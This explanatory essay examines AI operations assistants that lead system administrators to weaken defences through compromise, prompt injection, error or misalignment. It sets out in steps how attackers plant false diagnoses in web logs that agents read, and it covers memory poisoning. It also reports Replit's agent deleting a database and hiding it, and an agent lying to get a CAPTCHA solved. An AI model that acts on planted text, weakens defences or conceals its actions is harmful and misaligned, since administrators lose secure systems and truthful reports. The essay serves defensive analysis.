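# AI assistants as unwitting social engineers of system administrators

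## What administrators do and where AI assistants advise them

Social engineering is the manipulation of people into unwittingly harming their own organisation's security. Humans have done most of it, for example by phoning and claiming to be from the IT department, or by writing a convincing email. AI assistants that run on language models now advise system administrators, and can cause the same harm if an attacker has taken control of them, if they have read text that an attacker planted, or if they are wrong. Here, "system administrator" means anyone with the privileges to change an organisation's systems or security settings, including on-call engineers, cloud engineers and help-desk staff who reset passwords.

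### The on-call case

An engineer at an online retailer is on call alone. Shortly after two in the morning, an alarm reports that the web shop is returning errors and customers cannot pay. The engineer asks the company's AI assistant what is wrong. The assistant answers that the shop cannot reach its database because the database refuses connections from public networks, and recommends lifting that restriction. The engineer lifts it, the errors stop, and the engineer goes back to bed. The database, which holds every customer's record, now accepts connections from machines unrelated to the shop.

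The retailer is invented, but Samaddar (2026), in *Reactive Incident Response with Azure SRE Agent*, staged nearly the same incident on Microsoft's cloud. Samaddar switched off public access to a test database, which cut off the web application that depended on it, and left Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent to find the fault. The agent acknowledged the alarm after one second and found the cause in about ten minutes. It offered three repairs: turn public access back on and allow traffic from Microsoft's cloud services, allow only the application's own addresses, or build a private connection. Samaddar approved the first, which was the fastest, and the application was working again about 20 minutes after the alarm. Samaddar warns that the new rule lets in any service on that cloud, and recommends the slower repairs for production systems.

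The agent correctly identified the setting that protected the database as the cause of the outage, and removing that protection ended the outage. The agent then confirmed the repair by counting successful calls to the database, 65 out of 65. The count shows that the application works, but not who else can now connect to the database.

### What an administrator can weaken

Administrators decide who may log in, which machines may connect to each other, which programs and versions run, and what the organisation records about all of this. They usually do so by setting rules in a central system. An administrator who relaxes the login rule therefore relaxes it for the whole staff, while an ordinary employee who falls for a scam gives away only what that employee could reach. The administrator's mistake is also easy to miss. A shop with an exposed database sells as well as it did before, so nobody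 has a reason to look at the setting again until someone has misused it.

A change that makes later harm easier is a weakened defence, whether or not any harm follows. There are five kinds.

| Kind | Example at the web shop | What it makes easier |
|---|---|---|
| Control switched off | The engineer disables a filter that screens incoming requests, because it blocks some genuine orders | Attack traffic reaches the shop unscreened |
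| Access widened | The engineer opens the database to public networks | Strangers can try stolen or guessed passwords on it |
| Software downgraded | The engineer puts back last year's payment module, because the new one crashes | Attackers can use flaws that the update had closed |
| Untrusted source added | The engineer lets the servers install a missing component from an unfamiliar site | Whoever runs the site can put code on the servers |
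| Logging or alerts silenced | The engineer turns off a noisy alarm for failed logins | A break-in goes unnoticed for longer |

Competent administrators make changes like these, and assistants recommend them, for good reasons. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, lists undoing a recent code change and raising the limit on how many requests a service will accept as typical advice from its AWS Ops Agent. Both are standard repairs, but undoing a change can bring back an old flaw, and a request limit may also be what slows down someone guessing passwords. In another AWS example, the agent recommends that an alarm on critical authentication systems go off after three failures in five minutes instead of 15 in 20 minutes. The opposite change would silence an alert. An administrator therefore has to know what a setting protects in that particular system to recognise harmful advice, because the same type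 of change can be safe in one case and harmful in another.

### Four channels

The simplest way for an assistant to advise an administrator is to answer a question in chat. The administrator reads the answer and carries out whatever follows from it. The assistant may know nothing about the organisation's systems beyond what the question contains.

An operations agent gathers its own evidence. It reads telemetry, meaning the logs, measurements and request traces that a running system records about itself, and often also tickets, code and runbooks, the written procedures that on-call engineers follow. It then diagnoses the problem and proposes a repair. The field is called AIOps, for artificial intelligence in IT operations. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026) sorts such agents into levels of autonomy, defined by which tools they may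 use to read, which they may use to write, and which checks they cannot bypass. Agents at the lowest level only retrieve and summarise. At higher levels they suggest hypotheses and manual steps, then draft configuration changes, and at the highest they apply changes and continuously verify the results. The survey, which covers work up to August 2026, found comparatively strong evidence for agents that read and diagnose, and much less complete evidence for agents that come close to making changes.

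An agent that requests approval has already prepared the change. AWS says its agent names the exact operation, its target and the steps for undoing it, and runs nothing until a person agrees. The administrator reads this short proposal and decides. Waiting for that decision can take up most of an incident. In a second demonstration by Samaddar, on a machine with an overloaded processor, the agent spent 32 of the 39 minutes waiting for permission to run a command that only read data.

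The last channel is a post in a shared forum or ticket. AWS gives the example of an agent that traced a burst of server errors to a recent code deployment and posted the cause and a recommended repair to Slack within five minutes of the alarm. At its Ignite conference in 2026, Microsoft added Azure SRE Agent to its chat product, Teams, as a team member with its own identity. These posts reach people who didn't ask the agent anything. A colleague starting work in the morning finds the diagnosis among messages from humans and may act on it without seeing the evidence.

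Advice can last even longer when it enters a runbook. *Human-in-the-Loop Runbook Improvement with Agentic Support Automation* (2026) describes a team of eight on-call engineers who worked with an operations agent on every incident for eight weeks. The agent drafted runbook changes from its findings and asked the engineers to review them. The researchers told the engineers that they remained the decision-makers, but updating documentation had a lower priority than live incidents. If a tired reviewer accepts a mistaken change, later engineers will read it as their own team's procedure.

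### How security and operations staff use assistants

The best-documented users of AI assistants are analysts in security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's networks and sort real attacks from false alarms. Many of them investigate systems more than they change them, so findings about them apply only partly to administrators, but they decide which alarms anyone acts on.

Singh, Tariq and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs in the SOC*, analysed 3,090 queries that 45 analysts at the security firm eSentire put to GPT-4 over ten months. The analysts wanted to understand, analyse or write a command in 31% of the queries, to have text written or edited in 22%, and to get help with code in 11%. Only about 4% asked for a verdict, such as whether something was malicious. Use grew from fewer than ten queries a day to more than 30, though a minority of the analysts accounted for most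 of it.

Singh and colleagues conclude that analysts keep the decision for themselves, but this may understate the model's influence. An analyst who asks what an unfamiliar command does, and is told that it belongs to a routine update, has largely been told that the command is harmless without asking for that judgment. The data are also old, running from May 2023 to March 2024, and the model had no access to the internet or the firm's internal systems. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) classes the study as evidence from real operations, but in the weaker category reserved for vendors' reports and preprints.

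By 2026 some analysts had assistants that investigated on their own. Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, built one for a university's security operations centre and studied how six analysts used it on 108 tickets from late April to the end of July. The assistant gathered evidence with read-only tools, then drafted a report with a verdict and a recommendation. The analysts reused some or all of its text on 91% of the tickets, agreed with its verdict on 67% and kept its recommendation on 69%. On the remaining 34 tickets, they deleted the proposed action and filed the report without one.

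These analysts did not accept everything, but whenever they corrected the recommended action, they made it less cautious. Banstola and colleagues found no ticket on which an analyst added or stepped up an action that the assistant had not recommended. Nobody independently checked the assistant's accuracy, so it may not have missed anything. If it did, removing excess caution would not have caught the omission.

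*From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (Thurner, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 25 security practitioners from 17 organisations, held between January 2025 and April 2026. Most valued language models for repetitive work such as reports but rejected them for core decisions such as detecting and analysing incidents. Their concern had shifted from false alarms, the traditional burden of the job, to real attacks that people miss because they rely too much on the model. *Like a Hammer, It Can Build, It Can Break* (Nath, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examined 892 Reddit posts up to September 2025 and found that practitioners there made a similar distinction. They mostly described the tools as support for their own decisions and rarely let them act alone from start to finish. They mentioned general products such as ChatGPT far more often than products made for security work.

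For operations staff, who more often have the power to change systems, the figures come largely from companies that sell the tools. In March 2026 Microsoft reported that more than 1,300 agents were running on its own services and had mitigated over 35,000 incidents. By August, according to Microsoft's *Try Azure SRE Agent with no always-on charges* (2026), the agent covered over 3,000 internal services and had processed more than 1.5 million incidents, resolving up to half of them without a human. A growth rate cannot be calculated from the two announcements because they count different things, but they describe use far beyond a trial.

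*How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes how an engineer on the team that runs Kiro, a coding product from AWS, worked with an agent on an incident. An alarm went off at 2:33 on a Sunday morning. Less than 14 minutes later, the agent had posted a diagnosis on the ticket that ruled out competing explanations and recommended a next step. The engineer read it and replied with one sentence. Reading made up 96.9% of the agent's tool calls, so the agent changed very little itself and had its influence through the diagnosis that the engineer read.

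In a survey by the monitoring company Catchpoint, the share of respondents optimistic about AI rose from 25% to 60% in a year, while the share of sceptics fell from 44% to 21%. The survey drew 418 responses in July and August 2025, according to APMdigest. LogicMonitor, another monitoring company, reports from the same survey that most respondents were at least somewhat comfortable with AI suggestions during an incident. Only 13% felt very or extremely confident that they could assess the reliability of AI components.

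### How a model reads, and why planted text can steer it

A language model processes its input as a single sequence of tokens, which are fragments of text. The company's standing instructions, the engineer's question, 500 lines of log and a web page all go into that same sequence. The model uses the whole sequence to compute which token is likely to come next, adds that token to the end, and repeats this until the answer is complete.

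Developers mark where each part of the model's input begins and train the model to give some parts more authority than others. This training produces a tendency, which is strong in good models, but nothing in the computation forces the model to treat a stretch of text purely as material to examine. Ordinary software can enforce that separation. For example, a shop's program can send its database a query and a customer's name separately, so that the name never runs as part of the query, whatever the customer typed. A model has no equivalent way to receive a log. It also can't ignore the log's contents, because the engineer wants it to find a line that explains the fault.

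Prompt injection exploits this. An attacker places text where a model will read it, so that the model serves the attacker instead of its user. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* calls it a type of social engineering specific to conversational AI, and describes defence against it as an industry-wide challenge. OpenAI trains its models to tell trusted instructions from untrusted ones, but also uses monitoring, restrictions and requests for confirmation, which suggests that the training is not enough by itself.

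In the on-call case, the prompt injection could come from a stranger who types a sentence into the shop's order form without logging in to anything. The shop's software writes the failed order to its error log, which the operations agent reads while looking for the fault. Practitioners know of this danger. Thurner and colleagues left prompt injection off the list of risks they put to their interviewees, but the interviewees kept raising it.

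### Compromise, injection and error

The recommendation to open the database can thus have three causes, and the engineer may read the same words in each case.

In a compromise, an attacker has altered the assistant itself. The attacker can do this without access to the model, because an assistant's behaviour also depends on its standing instructions, its stored memories and the tools it calls. AWS's agent keeps memories of past investigations and can import tools from a curated collection that customers, partners and AWS staff have contributed to. At the university that Banstola and colleagues studied, analysts could write their own standing instructions for the assistant, and those who didn't used a shared default. Anyone who could tamper with that default could have changed the advice given to every analyst who used it.

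In a prompt injection, the assistant itself is unmodified, and its bad advice comes from text planted in material it has just read, such as a log. If a colleague asks the same question the next day, after the planted line has dropped out of the recent logs, the assistant may give sound advice, which makes the incident hard to reconstruct.

AI agents can make mistakes even when no attacker is involved. *Incident-Arena* (2026) tested how well they repair faults in real open-source applications running under load. The best model passed 64.3% of the time across 20 tasks. The failures included wrong diagnoses, incomplete repairs and unsafe changes introduced by the agents.

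## Social engineer, insider or faulty tool: what to call a misleading assistant

The engineer who opened the web shop's database could have received that advice from an assistant that was compromised, misled by injected text or simply mistaken. Security researchers already have names for people who cause this kind of harm, and the choice of name affects the investigation. An organisation that suspects a social engineer looks for an attacker, but one that sees only a faulty tool reports a bug and may never find any text that someone planted.

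### What counts as social engineering

*Analysis of Unintentional Insider Threats Deriving from Social Engineering Exploits* (Greitzer, Strozer and colleagues, 2014) defines social engineering as "manipulation of people to get them to unwittingly perform actions that cause harm". The harm can affect the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an organisation's assets, meaning that strangers can read them, someone can alter them, or the people who need them cannot use them. Actions that only make future harm more likely also count, so the engineer's change meets this part of the definition as soon as the database accepts outside connections, even if nobody steals a record.

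Their evidence is 28 incidents they found online, nearly all in news reports, and it predates assistants that run on language models. They describe social engineering as a confidence scheme that is usually one step in a longer fraud. The Software Engineering Institute's *Unintentional Insider Threats* (2014) supports this with a larger collection. Of its 44 cases that began with phishing or other social engineering, only 15 had a single stage. In the rest, attackers used what they gained from one deception to carry out another. Similarly, an attacker who gets an administrator to open a database still has to steal the data.

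Greitzer and colleagues sort the exploits first by whether the attacker interacts with anyone, and then by whether that interaction is electronic. They wrote only about deception between people, so the table adds the nearest equivalent involving an assistant.

| Exploit | Between people | With an assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Searching rubbish and public sources | The attacker collects facts about the target without contacting anyone | The attacker finds out which assistant a company uses and what it reads |
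| Shoulder surfing | The attacker watches someone type a password | No equivalent |
| Impersonation | The attacker plays a role, typically a person in authority | Planted text poses as an instruction from the company |
| Baiting | The attacker leaves an infected USB stick for a curious person to find | The attacker leaves text in a log or on a web page for the assistant to read |
| Fraudulent website | The victim follows a link that downloads malware | The assistant recommends the site as a source of software |
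| Pretexting | A real or invented scenario makes an unusual request seem reasonable | The assistant passes on a false explanation of an outage |
| Reverse social engineering | The victim asks the attacker for help with a problem that the attacker caused or made up | The administrator asks an assistant under the attacker's influence for help |
| Phishing | The attacker poses as a trusted party, usually by email, to obtain private data | The assistant presents the attacker's link as a security update |

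Greitzer and colleagues call their categories mutually exclusive but accept that an incident with several stages can fall into more than one. Attacks through an assistant routinely do. For example, a stranger who types a sentence into the shop's order form baits the assistant, and the false diagnosis the assistant then gives the engineer is a pretext.

### Whether a social engineer needs intent

The definition requires a person who unwittingly performs an act, but it does not specify a culprit. The phrase "to get them to" implies that somebody wants the act to happen, but they do not have to deliver the message themselves. For example, a con artist who mails a forged letter is a social engineer, but the postal worker who delivers it is not.

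An injected assistant is like a secretary who believes a forged letter and briefs the boss on it, adding figures from the company's own files. The attacker never contacts the engineer. The assistant turns the planted line into a diagnosis and presents it alongside genuine measurements, so the engineer takes the result for the work of the company's own tool. The attacker is still responsible for the manipulation, so the incident strictly meets the definition of social engineering, with the attacker as the social engineer and the assistant as the instrument.

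Some researchers describe the assistant as also a victim. *When Bots Take the Bait* (2026), a paper on AI agents that use websites, argues that these agents lack scepticism and inherit the blind spots that social engineers exploit in humans. This fairly describes how an injection begins, since the planted text has to influence the assistant before it can reach anyone else. But Greitzer and colleagues define social engineering as the manipulation of people, and an assistant is not a person. OpenAI's description of prompt injection as a type of social engineering fits their definition only when a person acts on the result.

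A compromised assistant also meets the definition if the attacker altered it to steer the people who consult it. If the attacker had another aim, such as copying the data that passes through the assistant, any bad advice that results is an unintended side effect.

An assistant whose mistaken advice leaves a database open to strangers resembles a social engineer in its effect, but nobody involved wanted the database exposed. The advice is wrong in the way a sincere colleague's can be, and that is not manipulation. Greitzer and colleagues make the same distinction among humans, separating social engineering from incidents in which employees expose information without dealing with any outside party, for example by posting it in a public database.

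If social engineering were defined only by its effects, the term would also cover outdated manuals and mislabelled switches, and it would no longer show investigators whether there is an attacker to find. One can object that manipulation doesn't require intent. Developers train assistants partly on human ratings, and people tend to prefer answers that sound confident, so the persuasive tone of a wrong answer is not quite an accident. However, the ratings reward answers that people like, not answers that get administrators to expose databases.

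The objection is stronger for an assistant that deceives people to reach a goal of its own. OWASP, a non-profit foundation known for its lists of software security risks, includes "misaligned and deceptive behaviours" in its guide to threats involving AI agents. The guide describes them as harmful strategies that can develop without malicious input, and separates them from hallucinations, which are plausible falsehoods that a model produces in error. In one of its examples, an agent hired a human to solve a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep bots out of websites, and falsely claimed to have a vision impairment.

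No outsider planted that lie, and it served the agent's task. If the task had required a weakened defence, the definition would arguably fit the agent itself, whether or not software has intentions. Misalignment would thus be a fourth cause of harmful advice, and the only one in which the assistant could be the social engineer rather than the instrument. Telling the causes apart helps someone decide, after an incident, whether to search the logs for planted text.

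### The administrator as an unintentional insider

Social engineering describes what someone does to the administrator. The literature on insider threats starts from the administrator's own position inside the organisation. Greitzer and colleagues define an unintentional insider threat in four clauses:

1. The person is a current or former employee, contractor or business partner.
2. The organisation has, or once had, given this person access to its network, systems or data.
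3. The person acts, or fails to act, without malicious intent.
4. The person thereby unwittingly causes harm, or makes serious future harm substantially more likely.

The on-call engineer fits all four. So does a help-desk worker at an outside firm, because contractors and business partners count. "Fails to act" covers an analyst who closes a genuine alarm because an assistant called it routine. "Substantially" excludes some changes. For example, restoring an old software version raises the risk very little if its known flaw is in a feature nobody can reach.

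The Software Engineering Institute explains that its researchers later added the word "unwittingly" to the definition, when they began studying social engineering, to stress that these insiders mostly do not know or understand the impact of what they do. Such insiders can still break a rule on purpose. The institute's example is a guard who skips badge checks and lets in someone who sets the building on fire. Like the guard, an engineer who bypasses the usual review because the shop is losing orders knowingly breaks a rule without meaning to cause harm.

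The case is different if the engineer reads the assistant's three options, understands that the fastest one opens the database to unrelated machines, and accepts this for an hour to get payments working. If someone breaks in during that hour, the fourth clause does not fit well, because the engineer took the risk knowingly. The clause does fit if the assistant never mentioned that unrelated machines would have access. The same change by the same person can therefore meet the definition or not, depending on what the assistant explained.

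Whatever causes an assistant's bad advice, the person who follows it is an unintentional insider. This was true of an employee at Meta who acted on an AI agent's wrong advice, although no attacker had deceived anyone. If the advice comes from prompt injection rather than plain error, the administrator who follows it is also a victim of social engineering.

### Whether the assistant is an insider too

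The assistant clearly meets only the second clause, because it has authorised access, often to more telemetry than any single engineer reads. It is not an employee or a contractor. The company that sells it may well be a business partner, but then the insider would be the vendor or its staff. The terms "malicious intent" and "unwittingly" exist to distinguish between people who could have meant or known what they did, so they apply to an assistant only in the sense that they apply to a thermostat, which also has no intent or knowledge.

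Research on malicious insiders relies even more on human psychology. It looks for motives such as money or revenge, grievances such as a missed promotion, and warning signs such as hostility towards a manager or copying files shortly before resigning. A mistaken assistant has no motive, and in a prompt injection the motive belongs to the attacker, who may never have dealt with the company before. Looking for grievances in the assistant would therefore not reveal either problem.

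Greitzer and colleagues group the possible contributing factors for unintentional insiders differently. Demographic factors include age, gender, personality and culture, though the studies they reviewed found inconsistent effects for age and gender. Human factors include inattention, lack of knowledge, poor judgment and stress. In one of their cases, a victim received a phishing message late at night and answered without fully analysing it. Organisational factors include workload, confusing security systems and managers who value operations over security.

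Most of these factors, such as fatigue, describe the engineer and not the assistant. The organisational factors carry over best, because managers decide what the assistant may read, who may edit its instructions, and whether anyone audits these permissions. Greitzer and colleagues warn organisations not to rely on the security they set up when they first installed a system. The warning applies equally to an assistant whose access nobody has reviewed since the trial.

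Some methods for detecting insider threats can be adapted to AI agents. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026) advises organisations to watch agents for behavioural drift, unexpected tool use and new communication partners, and to treat anomalies as they would treat insider threats. This can expose an agent that starts copying files. It is less likely to expose one that gives bad advice, because the agent can read its usual logs and post its usual kind of diagnosis, with only the content of the diagnosis changed.

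An assistant that stays compromised is the closest match to a human insider. An attacker might alter the model or poison its knowledge base (the documents and stored notes it consults). The assistant then keeps its legitimate access and its users' trust while working for an outsider's benefit, much like an employee whom a rival has recruited. OWASP describes a scenario in which an attacker gradually changes an AI security system's memory until the system classifies malicious activity as normal. Sotiropoulos cites an attack on the stored memory of Google's Gemini, after which the model could still give wrong answers and act under the attacker's influence weeks later.

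An assistant can also be compromised before it reaches its users. OWASP lists a case in which an attacker put destructive instructions into the public code repository of Amazon's Q coding assistant. Amazon published the altered version without noticing, and it reached thousands of developers. The instructions did not work as the attacker intended, so the case shows more about how such an attack can reach users than about the damage it can do. The same guide describes a hypothetical scenario in which a manipulated agent writes infrastructure scripts with hidden commands that extract secrets and switch off logging. Switching off logging weakens the system's defences, and an administrator might approve it along with everything else in the script.

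Even a recruited employee is an imperfect match for a misleading assistant. The employee misleads the few colleagues who work nearby, whereas a poisoned knowledge base misleads every administrator who consults it, on every shift. The organisation can also restore an earlier copy of the assistant and compare it with the current one, which it can't do with an employee, but this only works if someone kept a clean copy and knows when the assistant was last clean.

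### Nadella's argument, and a defective product with a personality

Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, is the best-known advocate of the insider comparison. His company sells the agent that reopened the database in Samaddar's test. Nadella's argument in *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era* (2026) starts from the premise that engineers can trace the behaviour of ordinary software to a particular piece of code, but cannot trace a model's output to particular training data or settings inside the model. Yet companies give models access to sensitive data and let them take critical actions.

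Nadella adds that companies have decades of practice managing employees, who are also powerful actors whose minds they can't inspect. They establish each employee's identity, limit their privileges and log their activity. He wants companies to do the same with models, "not because they are necessarily malicious" but because any capable actor with access can make mistakes or fall under someone else's control. He says the controls must sit outside the model, and an organisation should assume from the start that the model is compromised. Neely reports in *Treat your AI models as insider risk* (2026) that Nadella repeated the argument to a bank's audience in Sydney in November. Neely adds that companies judge ability and grant authority separately, so a brilliant analyst does not get signing rights over the treasury account.

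This argument applies whether the assistant was compromised or made an error, even if no one knows which. That is an advantage over the term "social engineering", which requires a manipulator.

Critics can reply that the term "insider" gives a defective product a personality. When a car's brakes fail, the manufacturer recalls the car, but when an employee causes harm, people ask why the employer didn't supervise more closely. Calling a model an insider therefore shifts attention from the company that built it to the company that bought it. The Business Index's *Microsoft's Satya Nadella Tells Businesses to Treat AI as an Insider Threat* (2026) makes roughly this complaint in a mocking tone. It says that the biggest seller of workplace AI has told customers to treat its product as a potential mole, and that the cost and liability fall on them.

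The essay gives the critics some support. Nadella writes that a provider's assurances do not relieve users of responsibility for what a model does on their behalf. He asks for prompt disclosure when systems fail, including which controls failed, but does not discuss who should pay for the damage. He also traces his central rule to a security principle from the 1970s, that a program must not be able to tamper with the mechanisms that enforce its permissions. Because that principle was about programs, one can adopt his controls without thinking of the model as an employee.

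However, none of the controls Nadella proposes relies on the model having a character. The comparison is useful for deciding how much access to grant, but not for assigning blame. It also doesn't fully address advice, because his controls mainly govern what a model can access and do. In the on-call case, the engineer opened the database using their own permissions, so an assistant with read-only access would have caused the same exposure.

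### Confused deputies, phishing and bad manuals

A confused deputy is a program that a user tricks into misusing authority that the program has and the user lacks. In the standard example, a compiler has permission to write to a company's billing file. A user asks it to save its output under that file's name, and the compiler overwrites the bills. Sotiropoulos describes a version with agents, in which a coding assistant's powerful access token for a code repository leaks to a second agent that should have fewer privileges. An attacker sends the second agent a request, and it makes a private repository public.

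Neither case requires anyone to persuade a human. If the shop's operations agent reads a planted line and opens the database itself, it is a confused deputy, and removing its permission to change the database prevents the harm. If it instead recommends the change and the engineer carries it out, the engineer supplies the authority, so the deception has to work on the engineer. An agent that asks for approval combines the two, because it holds the permission but cannot use it until the engineer agrees.

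Phishing involves persuading a person, but usually through a false identity. Greitzer and colleagues define it as impersonating a trusted party to gain access to private data, and break it into a hook (the convincing email or website), a lure (the incentive) and a catch (the information the victim gives away). Their list of suspicious signs includes generic greetings, poor spelling, unusual senders and web addresses that don't belong to the supposed sender.

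An injected assistant's message really does come from the company's own tool, in its usual place and with its usual spelling, so an administrator who has learned to check senders would find nothing wrong. The administrator is offered an end to the outage, and the attacker gets a changed setting instead of a password. An injected assistant can also be used for ordinary phishing. OWASP describes a compromised assistant that tells a user to click on a malicious link disguised as a security update. The link leads to an ordinary phishing page, and the user may still be able to recognize the attack from its address.

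A mistaken assistant is most like bad documentation. An outdated runbook can include an instruction to open a database to public networks, and an engineer may follow it for the same reason they would follow an assistant's advice, which is that it usually works. Nobody would call the runbook a social engineer. If an attacker had added the instruction, the attacker would be the social engineer, whether the engineer read it in the runbook or got it from an assistant.

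An assistant differs from a bad manual in ways that matter to the engineer. A manual describes a general case, and the engineer has to judge whether the current outage is an example of it. The assistant names the company's own database, quotes its error messages and presents that judgment as already made. If the engineer has doubts, the assistant can give more reasons. A mistake in a manual also stays there until someone corrects it, so the next reader can find it, whereas an assistant's mistake may be gone by the next day.

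### Where OWASP draws the line

In December 2025 OWASP published its Top 10 for Agentic Applications for 2026, a list of the security risks it considers most critical for AI agents. The ninth is "Human-Agent Trust Exploitation". Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025) summarise it in the post that launched the list, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*: "Confident, polished explanations misled human operators into approving harmful actions." They say the ten risks are not theoretical and name an example for six of them, but not for this one.

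A month later, Sotiropoulos gave the example of an assistant that tells a finance worker a payment to a supplier is safe because it has verified the policy requirements. An attacker has influenced the verification by planting a false entry in the assistant's memory, and the worker approves a fraudulent payment. At the web shop, the equivalent would be an assistant that tells the engineer company policy permits public access to the database. The engineer would then approve a change based on a check that the attacker had corrupted.

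OWASP's category thus depends on who takes the harmful step. Other entries, such as "Agent Goal Hijack" and "Tool Misuse and Exploitation", cover cases where an attacker redirects an agent that then acts alone. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (2026), a paper about an AI agent that can control email, payments and devices, similarly places trust exploitation mainly in the interaction between human and agent, not in the agent's internal reasoning. The payment example, however, belongs under two headings, because the attacker first had to corrupt the agent's memory, which OWASP lists as a separate risk. The OpenClaw paper also extends the category to agents that act without asking for confirmation, although in that case nobody has misled the user into approving anything.

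OWASP treats intent much as Greitzer and colleagues do. Sotiropoulos's definition of trust exploitation begins with attackers, who use deception, emotional manipulation or false explanations to obtain approvals. The corresponding entry in OWASP's threat guide, "Human Manipulation", also involves an attacker, whose method it describes as social engineering through AI. OWASP's 2025 list for language-model applications covers honest errors separately, under "Misinformation", an entry for false but credible outputs that mislead users and can lead to security breaches. The security company Aikido extends trust exploitation to misaligned agents, in which case no outside attacker would be needed.

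The insider comparison appears under the tenth risk, "Rogue Agents", which Sotiropoulos describes as compromised or malicious agents that act as autonomous insider threats. According to PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI10*, a security vendor's summary of the entry, an injection or a tampered component can be the initial cause, but an agent counts as rogue because of its later behaviour. A persistently compromised assistant could therefore fall under this risk for its conduct and under trust exploitation for each approval it obtains.

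OWASP's publications classify one of the best-known cases differently. Replit's AI coding agent deleted a production database and produced misleading results that hid the loss. Sotiropoulos and colleagues list it as an example of a rogue agent, and Sotiropoulos quotes Replit's chief executive as saying that the agent "hid it and lied about it". The threat guide lists the same incident under supply chain attacks, although its explanation mentions no attacker. The guide attributes the incident to poor separation between test and production systems, tools that ran without isolation, and unvalidated instructions.

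## Pretexting: false explanations that reach the administrator through the assistant

Pretexting means using a real or invented scenario to get someone to do what they would not ordinarily do. For example, a help-desk worker would not give a stranger access to an employee's account but would help an employee who is locked out, so the stranger phones and pretends to be that employee.

A good pretext starts from a plausible problem, preferably one the target deals with every week. The request fits the problem, so the target sees granting it as a way to solve the problem. The story also contains details that only an insider should know, which the target takes as evidence that the rest is true. An assistant can pass a story like this to an administrator without anyone making a phone call, and it can supply the insider details itself.

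### The caller with the broken phone

HC3's *Social Engineering Attacks Targeting IT Help Desks in the Health Sector* (2024), an alert from the US health department's cybersecurity centre, describes criminals who phoned the help desks of health organisations. They called from a local area code and claimed to be employees in financial roles. When asked for proof, they gave the last four digits of the employee's social security number, the corporate ID number and other personal details. HC3 believes they probably got these details from professional networking sites and earlier data breaches.

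The callers said their phone was broken, so they could not log in or receive the codes the organisation required in addition to a password. They asked the help desk to enrol a new device for the codes, and it did. The criminals then targeted logins for payers' websites and submitted forms to change bank details there. They also used employees' email accounts to tell payment processors to send legitimate payments to bank accounts the criminals controlled, and moved the money overseas.

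Phones often break, and enrolling a new one is the normal response. The help desk also had an identity check, but the callers passed it because it relied on facts that outsiders could find elsewhere.

Such calls take preparation. FBI and CISA's *Scattered Spider* (2023), an advisory that US and foreign agencies updated in July 2025, describes how a criminal group of that name deceives a company's help desk. Its members first call to learn which steps a password reset requires. They then call employees and help desks to collect the information they need for one particular employee before asking for the reset. Each call gives somebody at the company a chance to become suspicious.

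### Logs that strangers can write to

The callers spoke to their victims directly, but in a mediated attack an intermediary picks up the bait and passes it to the victim. If the intermediary is an operations agent, telemetry is a good place to plant the bait, because much of it records what outsiders do.

When a visitor requests a web page that does not exist, the server typically logs the requested address, the page the visitor supposedly came from, and the browser's name. The visitor's software sends all three and can put any text in them. A failed login similarly leaves the attempted username in the log. Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, also list submitted forms, email headers and the domain names a computer looks up as places where an attacker can put text. They point out that someone who plants text on a web page has to wait for a user to retrieve it, whereas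 a server logs suspicious requests by design. An attacker can include a sentence explaining the attack away in the same request as the attack.

Records kept by cloud providers have the same weakness. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (Manivannan and Alharthi, 2026) calls cloud telemetry "partly adversary authored" because providers record file names and browser names exactly as the client sent them. Providers are right to do this, since an altered log would be worse evidence. But Manivannan and Alharthi warn that when a system uses a language model to read the log, an analyst could trust a false account because the system's other findings are sound. They built such a system to investigate intrusions and acknowledge that their prototype lacks the protection it needs against this.

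Outsiders can write only part of a log. The server supplies the time, the error code and the amount of memory in use. An attacker can influence some of these values, for example by causing errors, but cannot turn them into sentences. The planted text therefore appears among genuine measurements. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes telemetry as "an observation channel that an adversary can write to".

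Attackers have long used false log entries to hide their activity or confuse investigators, often by abusing the log's format so that one entry looks like two. An attacker who wants to mislead an operations agent can leave the format intact, because an ordinary entry about a failed request can contain a false diagnosis.

### A false diagnosis and a matching repair

Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues developed and tested this attack in *When AIOps Become “AI Oops”*, a study for the 2026 USENIX Security conference. Their attacker is an outsider with no special access who does not know which model the agent runs on or whether a person approves its repairs. The attack requires only that the organisation uses an operations agent, has a public website or similar interface, and records some of what visitors send.

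The attacker first examines the website from outside to find out which software it runs, and chooses a repair that would weaken the site. The attacker then writes a short text that gives a false cause for an error and recommends the harmful repair as the solution.

Next, the attacker sends the site many faulty requests with this text in every field that will take it. The logs record some of the resulting errors along with the text. The errors can also set off an alarm, which starts the agent's investigation. In the experiments, the alarm went off when the site returned more than 100 errors in 60 seconds. The agent looks for the cause, finds the planted explanation among the errors and proposes the repair, or carries it out if it has permission. The attacker can then exploit the weakened system.

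In this pretext, the site really is returning errors. The attacker caused them and lies only about why they occur.

In one run against a social network, one of the attacker's requests asked to follow a user but had planted text in place of the user's name. The application logged that no such user existed. The planted text blamed missing-page errors on the web server's lack of support for the current encryption standard, and recommended an upgrade from an additional software source. The agent checked network errors, lost data and memory use, then read the web server's log and adopted the false explanation. It recommended adding the attacker's source and installing the upgrade from there.

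An experienced engineer might have noticed that the explanation, though it sounds technical and concerns the right server, does not account for the errors. A server that cannot agree on encryption with a visitor normally sends no page at all, not even a "page not found" error.

### Why this is a pretext and not an order

The simplest prompt injections order the model to ignore its instructions and do something else. A model that obeys has abandoned its task, and developers train models to refuse such orders.

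The planted diagnosis doesn't change the agent's task. The agent is looking for the cause of an outage and a way to end it, and the text offers both. Pasquini and colleagues call the method "adversarial reward-hacking". In reward hacking, an AI system finds a shortcut that earns a good score without achieving what its designers wanted. Here the attacker plants the shortcut for the agent to find.

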